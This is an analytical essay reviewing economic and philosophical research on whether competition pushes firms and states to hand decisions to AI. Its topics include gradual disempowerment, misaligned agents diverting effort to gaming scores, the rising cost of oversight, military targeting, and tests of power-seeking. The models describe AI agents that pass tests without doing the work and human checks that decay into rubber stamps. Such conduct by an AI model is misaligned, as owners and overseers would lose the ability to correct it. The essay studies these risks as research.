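The paper also predicts that A-corps will waste their money and fail if they give spending powers to AI systems with conflicting goals. The survivors will therefore tend to pursue consistent goals, generally those of their senior AI managers. That would make the companies easier to govern through fines, but it wouldn't make their goals match their owners'. A perfectly aligned manager would need no salary, so this route to AI-held wealth also depends on some misalignment. To counter gradual disempowerment, the paper proposes taxing A-corps and redistributing the money, and banning AI from critical sectors if voters want that.

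### Whether poor control is bad for business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that markets will favour human control because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, did well, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

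Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, so the example doesn't show what markets would do on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies have often competed by cutting safety when the harm fell on others, as in American meatpacking and steamboats, and that regulation ended this kind of competition. They exclude military AI from their analysis. They also accept that if a company requires a person to approve every AI action, either approval will become a formality or the company will lose to a less safe competitor. They recommend audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdowns instead.

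This optimism depends partly on a prediction that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since improved greatly at both, so it is now harder to assume that a person with AI tools will always match an AI system working alone.

Their business argument doesn't depend entirely on that prediction, since nobody wants a system that loses money. But the argument applies mainly to mistakes that hurt the company using the system. The shipping companies' systems worked well, and the owners lost control because the systems were too useful to switch off.

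Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements tests how far markets can restrain AI that is misaligned. In the model that Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, describes, companies give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its company's profit, but also a score that the owner doesn't care about, such as passing a test without doing the work. It spends an amount *a* of its capacity on useful work and diverts an amount *b* to the score, until the last unit is worth the same in either use:

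m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is what useful work adds to expected profit. Y is output, γ measures how much AI contributes to it, and m is the share of income that companies expect to keep. The right side is what diversion adds to the score, where ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score and b₀ affects how fast its returns diminish.

If all agents divert more, less useful capacity remains, and companies would hire fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall. This makes the remaining useful work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every company, for instance through systems they share. Such a disaster would destroy income without affecting the agents' scores, so a greater risk makes useful work less attractive. In Pinter's example, a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, and the same economy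 can settle at any of three levels of diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a disaster | Share of income companies expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations would push the economy away from it. Useful capacity becomes about five times as valuable from the first outcome to the last, before counting the risk of disaster. That isn't enough to restrain the agents, because there is a much larger fall in the share of income that companies expect to keep.

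Pinter chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. If disasters reduced the agents' scores as much as they reduced profits, the feedback from risk would disappear. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion. Those answers are informed guesses about a stylised economy, and more pessimistic assumptions led to much larger losses.

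The model partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since prices restrain misaligned agents. But a single company has too little reason to worry about a disaster whose harm everyone would share. Owners in the model can also pay for checks on their agents, but if they all do, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. The model assumes that all wages and profits go to people, so it can't show whether AI would take over ownership.

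### What people could still trade

If AI did have goals of its own, people might stay well off because the AI needed them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines when this would happen. The model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and AI, and compares people's welfare with their welfare before AI, when they had all the resources.

AI also makes resources more productive for people. If it makes them four times as productive, people need only a quarter as much to live as well as before. Let h be the share they need for that, so h = 1/4, and let w be the share that keeps human labour and institutions working. AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. An AI that cares nothing for people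 can gain at most 1 − θ of its output from their help, so it will give up at most that share of resources. Trade can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of h and w).

With h at 0.25 and w below that, trade can work only while AI's independence is below 0.75. If sustaining human labour took 40 per cent of resources, the limit would be 0.6. If AI made resources ten times as productive for people, and human labour needed less than a tenth of resources, the limit would rise to 0.9. The limit never reaches 1, so an AI that didn't need people at all would have no reason to trade with them. The AI's capability affects this condition only indirectly, because a more capable AI will probably need people less.

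Even below the limit, people might get a bad deal. Suppose people need only 10 per cent of resources to keep working. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power might offer only that, which would leave them with about half their earlier welfare. They would still accept if a breakdown in relations would leave them worse off.

Threats could help people too, if the threatened penalties were large compared with what the AI produced. Laws could impose such penalties, but somebody has to enforce them. If the enforcer is another AI system, enforcement depends on whether that system is aligned. Mohseni also finds that selection can undermine alignment, because systems that share with people keep fewer resources to grow with. If aligned systems leave people 25 per cent of their resources, and inspectors catch 90 per cent of misaligned systems and confiscate a fifth of their resources, the expected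 penalty is only 18 per cent. Misaligned systems would then spread because they would lose less than aligned systems give up.

Some people would have more bargaining power than others. If AI could buy what it needed from several groups of people, they would undercut one another until none gained from the deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, could stay well off until AI was almost independent. Everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill much earlier. If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, everyone else would be bargaining with the people who controlled it. On both points, the model fits Davidson's expectation that power would be concentrated among a few people.

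But Mohseni measures welfare, not control. People could live better than they did before AI and still be unable to change any of its decisions. In an extension of the model, people also value being able to correct AI. Then, even if the AI has little use for their land or energy, they end up better off only if it cares about them enough to accept correction.

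## How strongly competition pushes firms and states to delegate

In the shipping example, an owner who refused to let AI set prices soon lost the company. Real owners and officials often have more freedom to refuse. How strongly competition pushes them to delegate depends on how much they lose by keeping a decision for themselves and how long they can bear the loss.

### Success without foresight

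Competition can favour a practice even if nobody adopted it for good reasons. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick it, though they may look far-sighted. Alchian thought that markets work in much the same way. Companies survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended.

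On this account, a manager who let AI set prices out of laziness would do as well as one who had studied the decision for a year, if the prices were good. But a company only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If none of the shipping companies let AI set prices, none would lose customers by taking a day to reply.

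Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance. So if a few companies that bet everything on AI are thriving in ten years, that alone won't show that the bet was good. We would also need to know how many others made the same bet and went bankrupt.

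Edith Penrose, an economist known for her theory of how companies grow, attacked this way of thinking in 1952. According to Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, her main objection was that it ignores what people intend. Companies grow because people want profits and make plans to get them, while plants that grow on the sunny side of a building have no wants or plans. She also thought that comparisons with biology made what happens in business seem inevitable and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. Levallois connects this concern to her reading about social Darwinism, including a remark by John D. Rockefeller that a large business grows by the survival of the fittest. Later in life she became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

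Companies with steady losses tend to close even if Penrose's objection is right, but the objection matters more for what people can do about it. In Alchian's example, travellers stranded on a road without petrol can set off again if the petrol moves to their road. Governments can similarly change which companies survive, for instance by requiring a pharmacist to sign every prescription. Companies can lobby for such rules, whereas Alchian's travellers had no way to influence where the petrol was.

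### How long weak companies survive

Firms can survive even when they are much less efficient than their competitors. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within narrowly defined American industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes, on average, almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. The paper cites estimates of more than five to one for China and India.

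These gaps also last. Roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a factory's lead or lag carries over from one year to the next. If that pattern continued, 8 to 33 per cent would remain after five years. Selection is not very fast, but more productive businesses are still more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have examined.

Companies can take a long time to fail. *Misallocation under the Shadow of Death* (Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda, 2023) found that sales and productivity start to decline well before a company closes. Lenders can prolong the decline. After the 2008 financial crisis, British banks kept some weak, indebted companies alive while more efficient ones had to close, according to a study summarised by AIM, a business school. Companies that disappear haven't always failed, either. In a VoxEU column on Japan, the economist Kwon finds that many of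 the productive companies that vanish from the figures merged or were acquired.

An owner who refuses to delegate may therefore have years to change course or campaign for a rule that binds everyone. But these studies mostly describe ordinary differences between businesses, so they can't show how long a company would last against rivals that kept improving because their AI did.

### A model of companies that automate too much

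Companies may adopt AI faster than is good even for their owners. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector in which laid-off workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales at every company in the sector.

Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the spending that the sector loses as a result, and N the number of companies. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and k measures how fast the difficulty rises. Each company does best by automating a share of its tasks equal to

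(s − ℓ/N)/k,

because it feels only its own share of the lost spending. If the owners could decide together, they would count all of it and choose

(s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so the saving per task, s, is 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest in the sector, so the sector's lost spending per task, ℓ, is 0.35. With four companies and k equal to 1, each company automates 0.7 − 0.35/4, or about 61 per cent of its tasks, although the owners would be best off if each automated 35 per cent.

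The table shows why they don't stop there. Each figure is the change in one company's profit per job it started with, as a fraction of the wage, compared with its profit when nobody in the sector automates.

| | The other three automate 35% | The other three automate 61% |
|---|---|---|
| **This company automates 35%** | +0.061 | −0.008 |
| **This company automates 61%** | +0.096 | +0.027 |

The company earns more at 61 per cent whatever the others do. When all four go that far, they lose more than half of their possible gain, and their workers' income falls by 43 per cent instead of 25. Unlike the two states with air defences, the companies can't solve this by trusting each other, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

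More competition makes this worse. A monopolist would automate 35 per cent of its tasks, two companies 53 per cent and twenty companies 68 per cent. More productive AI also widens the gap, because each company automates to take customers from the others, but none gains any when they all do it. Falling wages would make automation less attractive, somewhat as prices restrain misaligned agents in Pinter's model, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this only delays the problem. A basic income wouldn't change how much companies automate, but a tax of about 0.26 on each automated task would, because it equals the cost that automating the task imposes on other companies.

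The result depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, companies in the model would automate too little. The model also covers only one sector at one moment, and assumes identical companies whose owners spend nothing in that sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs aren't yet large enough for the effect to be visible in company profits.

The model's bigger limitation for judging who holds control is that it covers replacing workers with AI, not letting AI make decisions. A warehouse could replace 61 per cent of its staff while its owners still decided what to buy and build, and a shipping company could let AI set every price without dismissing anyone. Firms would face the same trap in handing over decisions if most of the harm fell on rivals or the public, but showing that it does would require an estimate of the harm.

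### Whether companies that use AI do better

Most companies now use AI, but few report that it has changed much. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 per cent of their companies used it. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly themselves, though on average for only an hour and a half a week. But *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, found gains in labour productivity, which varied by sector.

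Researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which 7 per cent of American companies said they used AI to produce goods or services, while 17 per cent said they used it in some part of the business. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a 2026 review, also warns that different data sources can lead to different conclusions about what AI does.

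Company accounts show a clearer difference. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87 per cent at companies that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7 per cent at those that didn't. The resulting gap of almost 10 per cent is about a seventh of the gap in Syverson's figures between a strong factory and a weak one in the same industry, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different businesses. A company could fall behind by that much and still be more productive than many of its competitors. The pressure would become serious if the gap widened every year.

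It is also hard to tell whether AI makes companies more productive or productive companies are more likely to adopt AI. In France, much of the productivity gap between companies that use AI and those that don't exists because more productive companies adopt it, except among companies that develop their own AI, according to research by Calvino and Fontanelli cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). In the United States, the companies most inclined to adopt AI might well have pulled ahead without it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's own data on ChatGPT Enterprise customers and found that, among listed American companies, adopters were larger and more valuable than the rest and spent more on research. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that technology companies were adopting AI very aggressively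 and other companies more slowly, though at an accelerating pace.

Adopting AI can even hurt businesses at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used census data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses and found that heavier use of AI initially went with slightly lower productivity. By one method, the loss was about 44 per cent for the businesses whose decision to adopt was most marginal. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked. Early adopters later grew faster than others. Between 2017 and 2021, greater use of AI went with 0.8 per cent growth in employment, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5 per cent.

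The faster growth applies only to businesses that survived the early losses, so it can't show that AI improves a company's chance of survival, a real-data example of Borel's coin-tossing problem. The early losses also give cautious owners a reason to wait, at least until others have found out what works.

The strongest evidence that AI itself causes growth comes from start-ups. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) describes an experiment with 515 of them, some of which learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. Their demand for labour didn't change, and they sought about 40 per cent less outside investment.

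Competition can spread AI through failure, copying or anticipation, and this experiment bears most directly on copying. A little information about other companies was enough to change what the start-ups did. The top tenth gained the most, though, so a typical company that copied its rivals might gain much less than the average. Young companies are also the easiest to change, because they have few habits to unlearn.

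Anticipation is harder to measure, but some executives are open about it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block. When Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs in February 2026, Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A rival's board might act on that prediction before it has its own evidence.

### Using AI and handing over decisions

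None of these figures measures how many decisions companies have handed to AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that the most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together. Someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise ten reports may rely on it heavily but can still decide what to do next.

Castellacci describes how KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, gave a purchased AI assistant 200,000 pages of records from moving clients' software between systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants saved about 90 minutes a day. The assistant had some influence because it could recommend which changes were safe, but the consultants still did the work. In customer support, by contrast, a system that answers customers directly has to decide what to tell each of them. Salesforce, a software company, replaced 4,000 support staff with such AI agents, according to Hemenway Falk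 and Tsoukalas. These decisions are small, and managers can take them back by hiring people again, though that gets harder the longer they wait.

Companies could move from one kind of use to the other simply because checking AI's work is no longer worth the money. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue, in a December 2025 paper that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarise, that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it effectively.

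A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that checking a decision takes an inspector a dollar's worth of effort, and that the owner can't see whether the inspector looked, so the owner pays a bonus for each error the inspector finds. If one decision in 20 is wrong, a bonus of $20 makes checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the bonus has to be $10,000. The owner will pay that only if a typical error would do at least that much damage.

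The owner could plant fake errors to keep the inspector alert. If one in every 100 decisions had a planted error, a bonus of about $100 for catching it would be enough. But the owner would still spend about a dollar per decision on checks that rarely find a real mistake, so many owners would rather keep an inspector who signs everything, or have no inspector.

Even a company without rivals feels pressure to stop checking its AI systems' work. Competition adds to that pressure because dropping the checks saves money immediately, while the rare errors come later. The pressure should be weakest where a single mistake could ruin the company, since even a reliable system is then worth checking. It is also weaker where the law holds a named person responsible, if courts enforce that and the person has time to do the checking.

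### AI developers

AI developers are the closest real case to the shipping companies. They compete on speed, their staff know how to use the systems, and a better model can help build the next one. In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI's help with research.

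If AI accounted for all of it, a similar developer that refused to use AI would fall behind each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Few developers could keep refusing for long. The assessment has limits, since AI does best on well-specified tasks and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster, which is itself a sign of competitive pressure.

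*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Suppose a researcher has ten three-hour tasks, gives them all to AI agents, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand. If the agents succeed 23 per cent of the time, this takes about 28 hours, compared with 30 hours without them. At 46 per cent it takes about 21 hours, and at 79 per cent about 11. The incentive to delegate can therefore go from negligible to very large within a year or so, even if the agents improve steadily.

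Most of this is delegation of tasks rather than of decisions about what to research or whether a result means anything. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models were still poor at making those decisions. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings.

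The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that let models choose between proposals might therefore steadily favour the worse ones without noticing, which is a good reason to keep people as judges. For now, competition among AI developers seems to favour teams in which people set the direction and AI does a growing share of the work. How long that lasts depends on whether the models' judgement improves as fast as their ability to finish tasks.

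### States rarely die

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states compete somewhat like companies. No higher authority protects them, so a state that defends itself badly is in danger, and states copy whatever works for the strongest. For instance, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other powers copied its general staff. On this view, one army's success with AI would be enough to make others adopt it.

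The historical sociologist Charles Tilly described how such competition reduced Europe from about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 to about 25 in 1900. Wars were expensive, so rulers built bureaucracies to collect taxes, and those who couldn't pay for an army often lost their territory to someone who could. Even so, the net loss was less than one per cent of the units a year, so selection took centuries to change the map.

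This pressure has been even weaker since 1945. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states have rarely eliminated other states by force since then, which she attributes largely to a norm against conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States reversed the annexation within months. A country that kept AI out of its armed forces would therefore be unlikely to cease to exist as a result.

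That weakens the argument that states must delegate to survive, but governments also worry about smaller losses. A state can survive and still lose a war, a province or its influence over its neighbours, and its leaders can lose their jobs. The norm against conquest could also weaken. So if competition makes states delegate to AI, it will mostly be because they copy other states or fear losing to them. Fear can work quickly, because military planners can prepare for a defeat before one happens.

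### Targeting in Iran and limits on military AI

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. Maven, a US military system built by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

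Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. How much a person can check before deciding depends on how much time they have. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so twenty officers on duty at all times could give each target almost half an hour of one person's attention, while two could give it less than three minutes. Two officers could still formally refuse a target, but they would have little chance to find out whether they should.

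Such speed has a clear military benefit, and other armed forces will have noticed it. But this doesn't show that the speed helped to win anything. A force that runs out of well-researched targets before it runs out of missiles gains little from quickly finding more targets. If some of those targets are schools, the force may also do itself great harm.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is over who may set limits on the military's use of Claude. The company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. But in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation,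 and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Here the pressure came from a customer rather than a rival company. A supplier that wants to limit delegation may lose business to one that doesn't, and in this case it also had to fight the government in court. Yet the government's argument was about keeping control. The government said that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted this. A state can want AI to do more and also want nobody else to control it, so the case doesn't show that the Pentagon is willing to give up control to AI, though it does show that a private company may be unable to stop it from doing so.

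Official policy in both the United States and China allows a great deal of delegation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and the country's armed forces have made preparing for it a goal. Such statements leave commanders to decide how much human judgement is enough, usually while watching what the other side is doing.

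The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. They may not need one if neither country would want to hand that decision to AI anyway. Agreements on targeting or drones would be harder, because each side would gain by quietly breaking them.

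### Who can afford to refuse

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Neither district will go bankrupt as a result, because public funds pay for the schools and most of their pupils live nearby.

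The benefits these districts are giving up are also uncertain, which makes AI easier to refuse. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education, published in November, found only 52 that could test cause and effect, and no use of AI that consistently helped students. The bans also restrict what students do, so administrators may still be using AI to draw up timetables or budgets. If private schools began to get much better results with AI tutors, parents would pressure the districts, but that would probably take years.

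Utah has been more willing to delegate, though in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

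Here the state sets the pace of delegation, so a rival company can't win customers by skipping the doctor's checks. The stages also produce some evidence, though not much. If the first 100 patients have no serious problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients with no serious problems, it could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, which may be low enough for skin cream but not for heart medicine. Utah's plan lightens the checks as the record gets longer, as one would expect from Bastani and Cachon, but officials chose this course in advance and can reverse it.

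Unlike the shipping companies, school districts and medical regulators cannot quickly lose their pupils or patients to competitors, and can legally bind everyone in their territory at once. An ordinary company in a crowded market has neither advantage, but it may not need them if its customers care little about speed or will pay to deal with a person.

### Where the pressure is strong, weak or unmeasured

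Competitive pressure to delegate to AI looks strongest among AI developers and in military targeting, where being slow is a serious disadvantage and rivals watch each other closely. It looks weak in public schools and licensed professions, and for the many companies that could fall 10 per cent behind and still survive. In most of the economy, it pushes companies to try AI, but there is little evidence that it makes them give up decisions they would rather keep.

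That may be because nobody has looked. Of the 44 studies of companies that Castellacci reviewed, only four record what the AI is for. Castellacci proposes that researchers describe each application separately, by how new it is, whether the company built or bought it, what it is meant to achieve, and what kind of technology it uses. Governments have begun to publish lists that make this possible, such as a US federal inventory with 3,611 entries. But a researcher could complete all four descriptions for the shipping companies' pricing system without learning that it had taken over the business. To show that, the lists would also have to record who can overrule each system, how often anyone does, and what the institution would lose by switching it off.

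## Whether control that arises by selection counts as power-seeking

The shipping companies' AI systems ended up running the whole route, but it isn't obvious that anything sought that power. Whether anything did depends on what makes behaviour "aimed" at gaining or keeping power, which is disputed. On a strict view, a system seeks power only if it foresees what it could do with it. On looser views, it is enough that the system behaves as if it wanted power, that its habits spread because they brought power, or that a company or market keeps moving towards the same result whatever its members want.

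### Foreseeing the use of power

Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* concerns only systems that plan and have strategic awareness. He counts a system as strategically aware if the model of the world it plans with is good enough to predict the effects of, say, gaining more computing capacity or trying to stop people from switching the system off.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. Thermostats and forest fires don't plan. A system that writes a business plan on request counts as planning only if it writes the plan to promote an objective it has.

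A system passes Carlsmith's planning test if it does something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans, whatever mechanism it uses. A planner can also consist of many parts that don't plan, so a company might qualify.

Bales discusses a stricter view of what it takes to have goals. On this view, based on the work of John Haugeland, nothing has goals unless it "gives a damn", which would require a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives this objection some weight but doubts that it is decisive. Future systems might give a damn, and systems that didn't might still pursue goals well enough to be dangerous.

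### Behaving as if power were the goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that having goals is largely a matter of behaving in ways that can be predicted well by assuming those goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he points out that you can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Assuming that a lectern wants to stay where it is also gives correct predictions, but you could make the same predictions just by knowing that it is a heavy object, so there is no reason to credit it with a goal.

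Mohseni applies this approach to whole populations of AI systems. A population's preferences summarize what its members reliably do and imply nothing about their inner states.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues also define power-seeking without reference to what goes on inside a system. One action seeks more power than another if it leads to a position from which an optimal agent could do better on average. Suppose each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best of two available outcomes is then worth 2/3 on average, and the best of three is worth 3/4, so a move that leaves three outcomes open seeks more power than one that leaves two. Turner and colleagues show that the move that seeks more power isn't always better, because it can be a detour. For example, someone who only wants to get home gains nothing by stopping at the bank.

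On its own, this definition is too broad. A nurse who works hard and gets promoted has more options than one who doesn't, but may have cared only about the patients. We could find out by seeing what the nurse does when good care and promotion conflict. Dennett's approach lets us tell the two goals apart because they would lead to different choices in that situation.

An experiment with pricing programs shows that behaviour can look planned without being planned. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs had no model of the market and couldn't communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually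 returned to high prices.

Anyone who assumed that the programs were running a cartel would have predicted this, so the programs do well on a behavioural test for seeking money, which is one kind of power. They probably fail Carlsmith's test, because they could not predict the effects of their prices.

### What a habit is for

Hearts are for pumping blood, although no heart intends anything. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains how this can be true. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise didn't help animals with hearts leave more descendants. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as most sperm fail to reach an egg.

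On this account, an AI system's habit of gathering resources has the function of gaining power if earlier versions of the system spread because the habit gained them power. The system doesn't need to know this, just as the liver fluke doesn't know why it drives ants up blades of grass.

It can be hard to tell why a trait spread. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy that sorts balls by letting only the smallest fall to the bottom. The smallest balls happen to be green, so green balls collect there, but the toy selects them for their size. Similarly, the AI systems that do the best work may also be the most entangled in a company's operations. If owners keep them for their work, the entanglement is incidental, like the balls' colour. One way to check is to see whether owners drop entangled systems that do poor work as readily as other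 poor systems. If they do, entanglement probably isn't why the systems spread.

Even if a habit has a function, the system that has it might not have a goal. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha thinks it makes sense for biologists to treat an organism as an agent if its traits evolved to serve the same overall end. This makes less sense if its parts work against each other, as when some genes spread at the expense of the rest. He is more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. A lineage of AI systems whose habits all helped it to gather resources might therefore have gathering resources as a goal, but the selection that produced the lineage would not.

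### Companies, markets and other processes

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent in its own right. An agent needs a view of how things are, aims, and the ability to act on that view to pursue those aims. A company meets these conditions if its procedures turn its members' opinions into consistent judgements and it acts on those judgements. Its judgements can then differ from those of most of its members.

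Suppose three directors are deciding whether to let AI set their company's prices, and the only reason to do so is to keep up with rivals.

| | Will rivals let AI set prices? | If they do, must we? | Should we let AI set prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors think rivals will hand pricing to AI, and most think the company would then have to follow, but most also vote against following. The board could avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows from them. It would then hand over pricing even though two of the three directors oppose this. So a company may count as seeking power even when most of the people who run it would rather it didn't.

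*The Ground of Optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after a disturbance. This definition covers companies, but also a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree. Nothing inside the system has to represent the target, so a market could qualify if it kept returning to the same course. Carlsmith, by contrast, lists balls rolling down hills among the things that don't plan.

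### Four cases

The tests' results differ most when AI gains control by selection. The table shows their results for an obedient AI system like those in the shipping example, Mohseni's AI variants, a company that uses AI to buy out its rivals, and a shipping route where every owner would prefer that all the companies stop racing.

| Case | Planning test | Behavioural test | Function test | Group or process test |
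|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient AI system that people hand ever more authority | No | No | Usually no | No |
| AI variants that spread because they keep resources | Not necessarily | Yes, but weakly | Yes | Not a group agent, but possibly an optimising system |
| A company that expands through its AI | Yes | Yes | Only if the habit of expanding spread because it worked | Yes |
| A market in which no member wants the result | No | Arguable | No | Not a group agent, but possibly an optimising system |

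The obedient system may understand what authority is good for, but it isn't power-seeking by the planning test because none of its plans aims to get more. Its behaviour is harder to classify. Good work earns the system more authority, so by Turner and colleagues' definition, working well is more power-seeking than working badly. But you would also expect a system that wanted authority to resist giving it up, or to pursue it at the expense of profits. This system does neither, so assuming that it wants to do its job predicts its behaviour better.

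The pricing system also fails the function test as long as owners copy it because it sets good prices. It could come to pass the test without any change to its code if owners could no longer judge the work and kept whichever systems were hardest to remove. Being hard to remove would then become part of the function of later copies.

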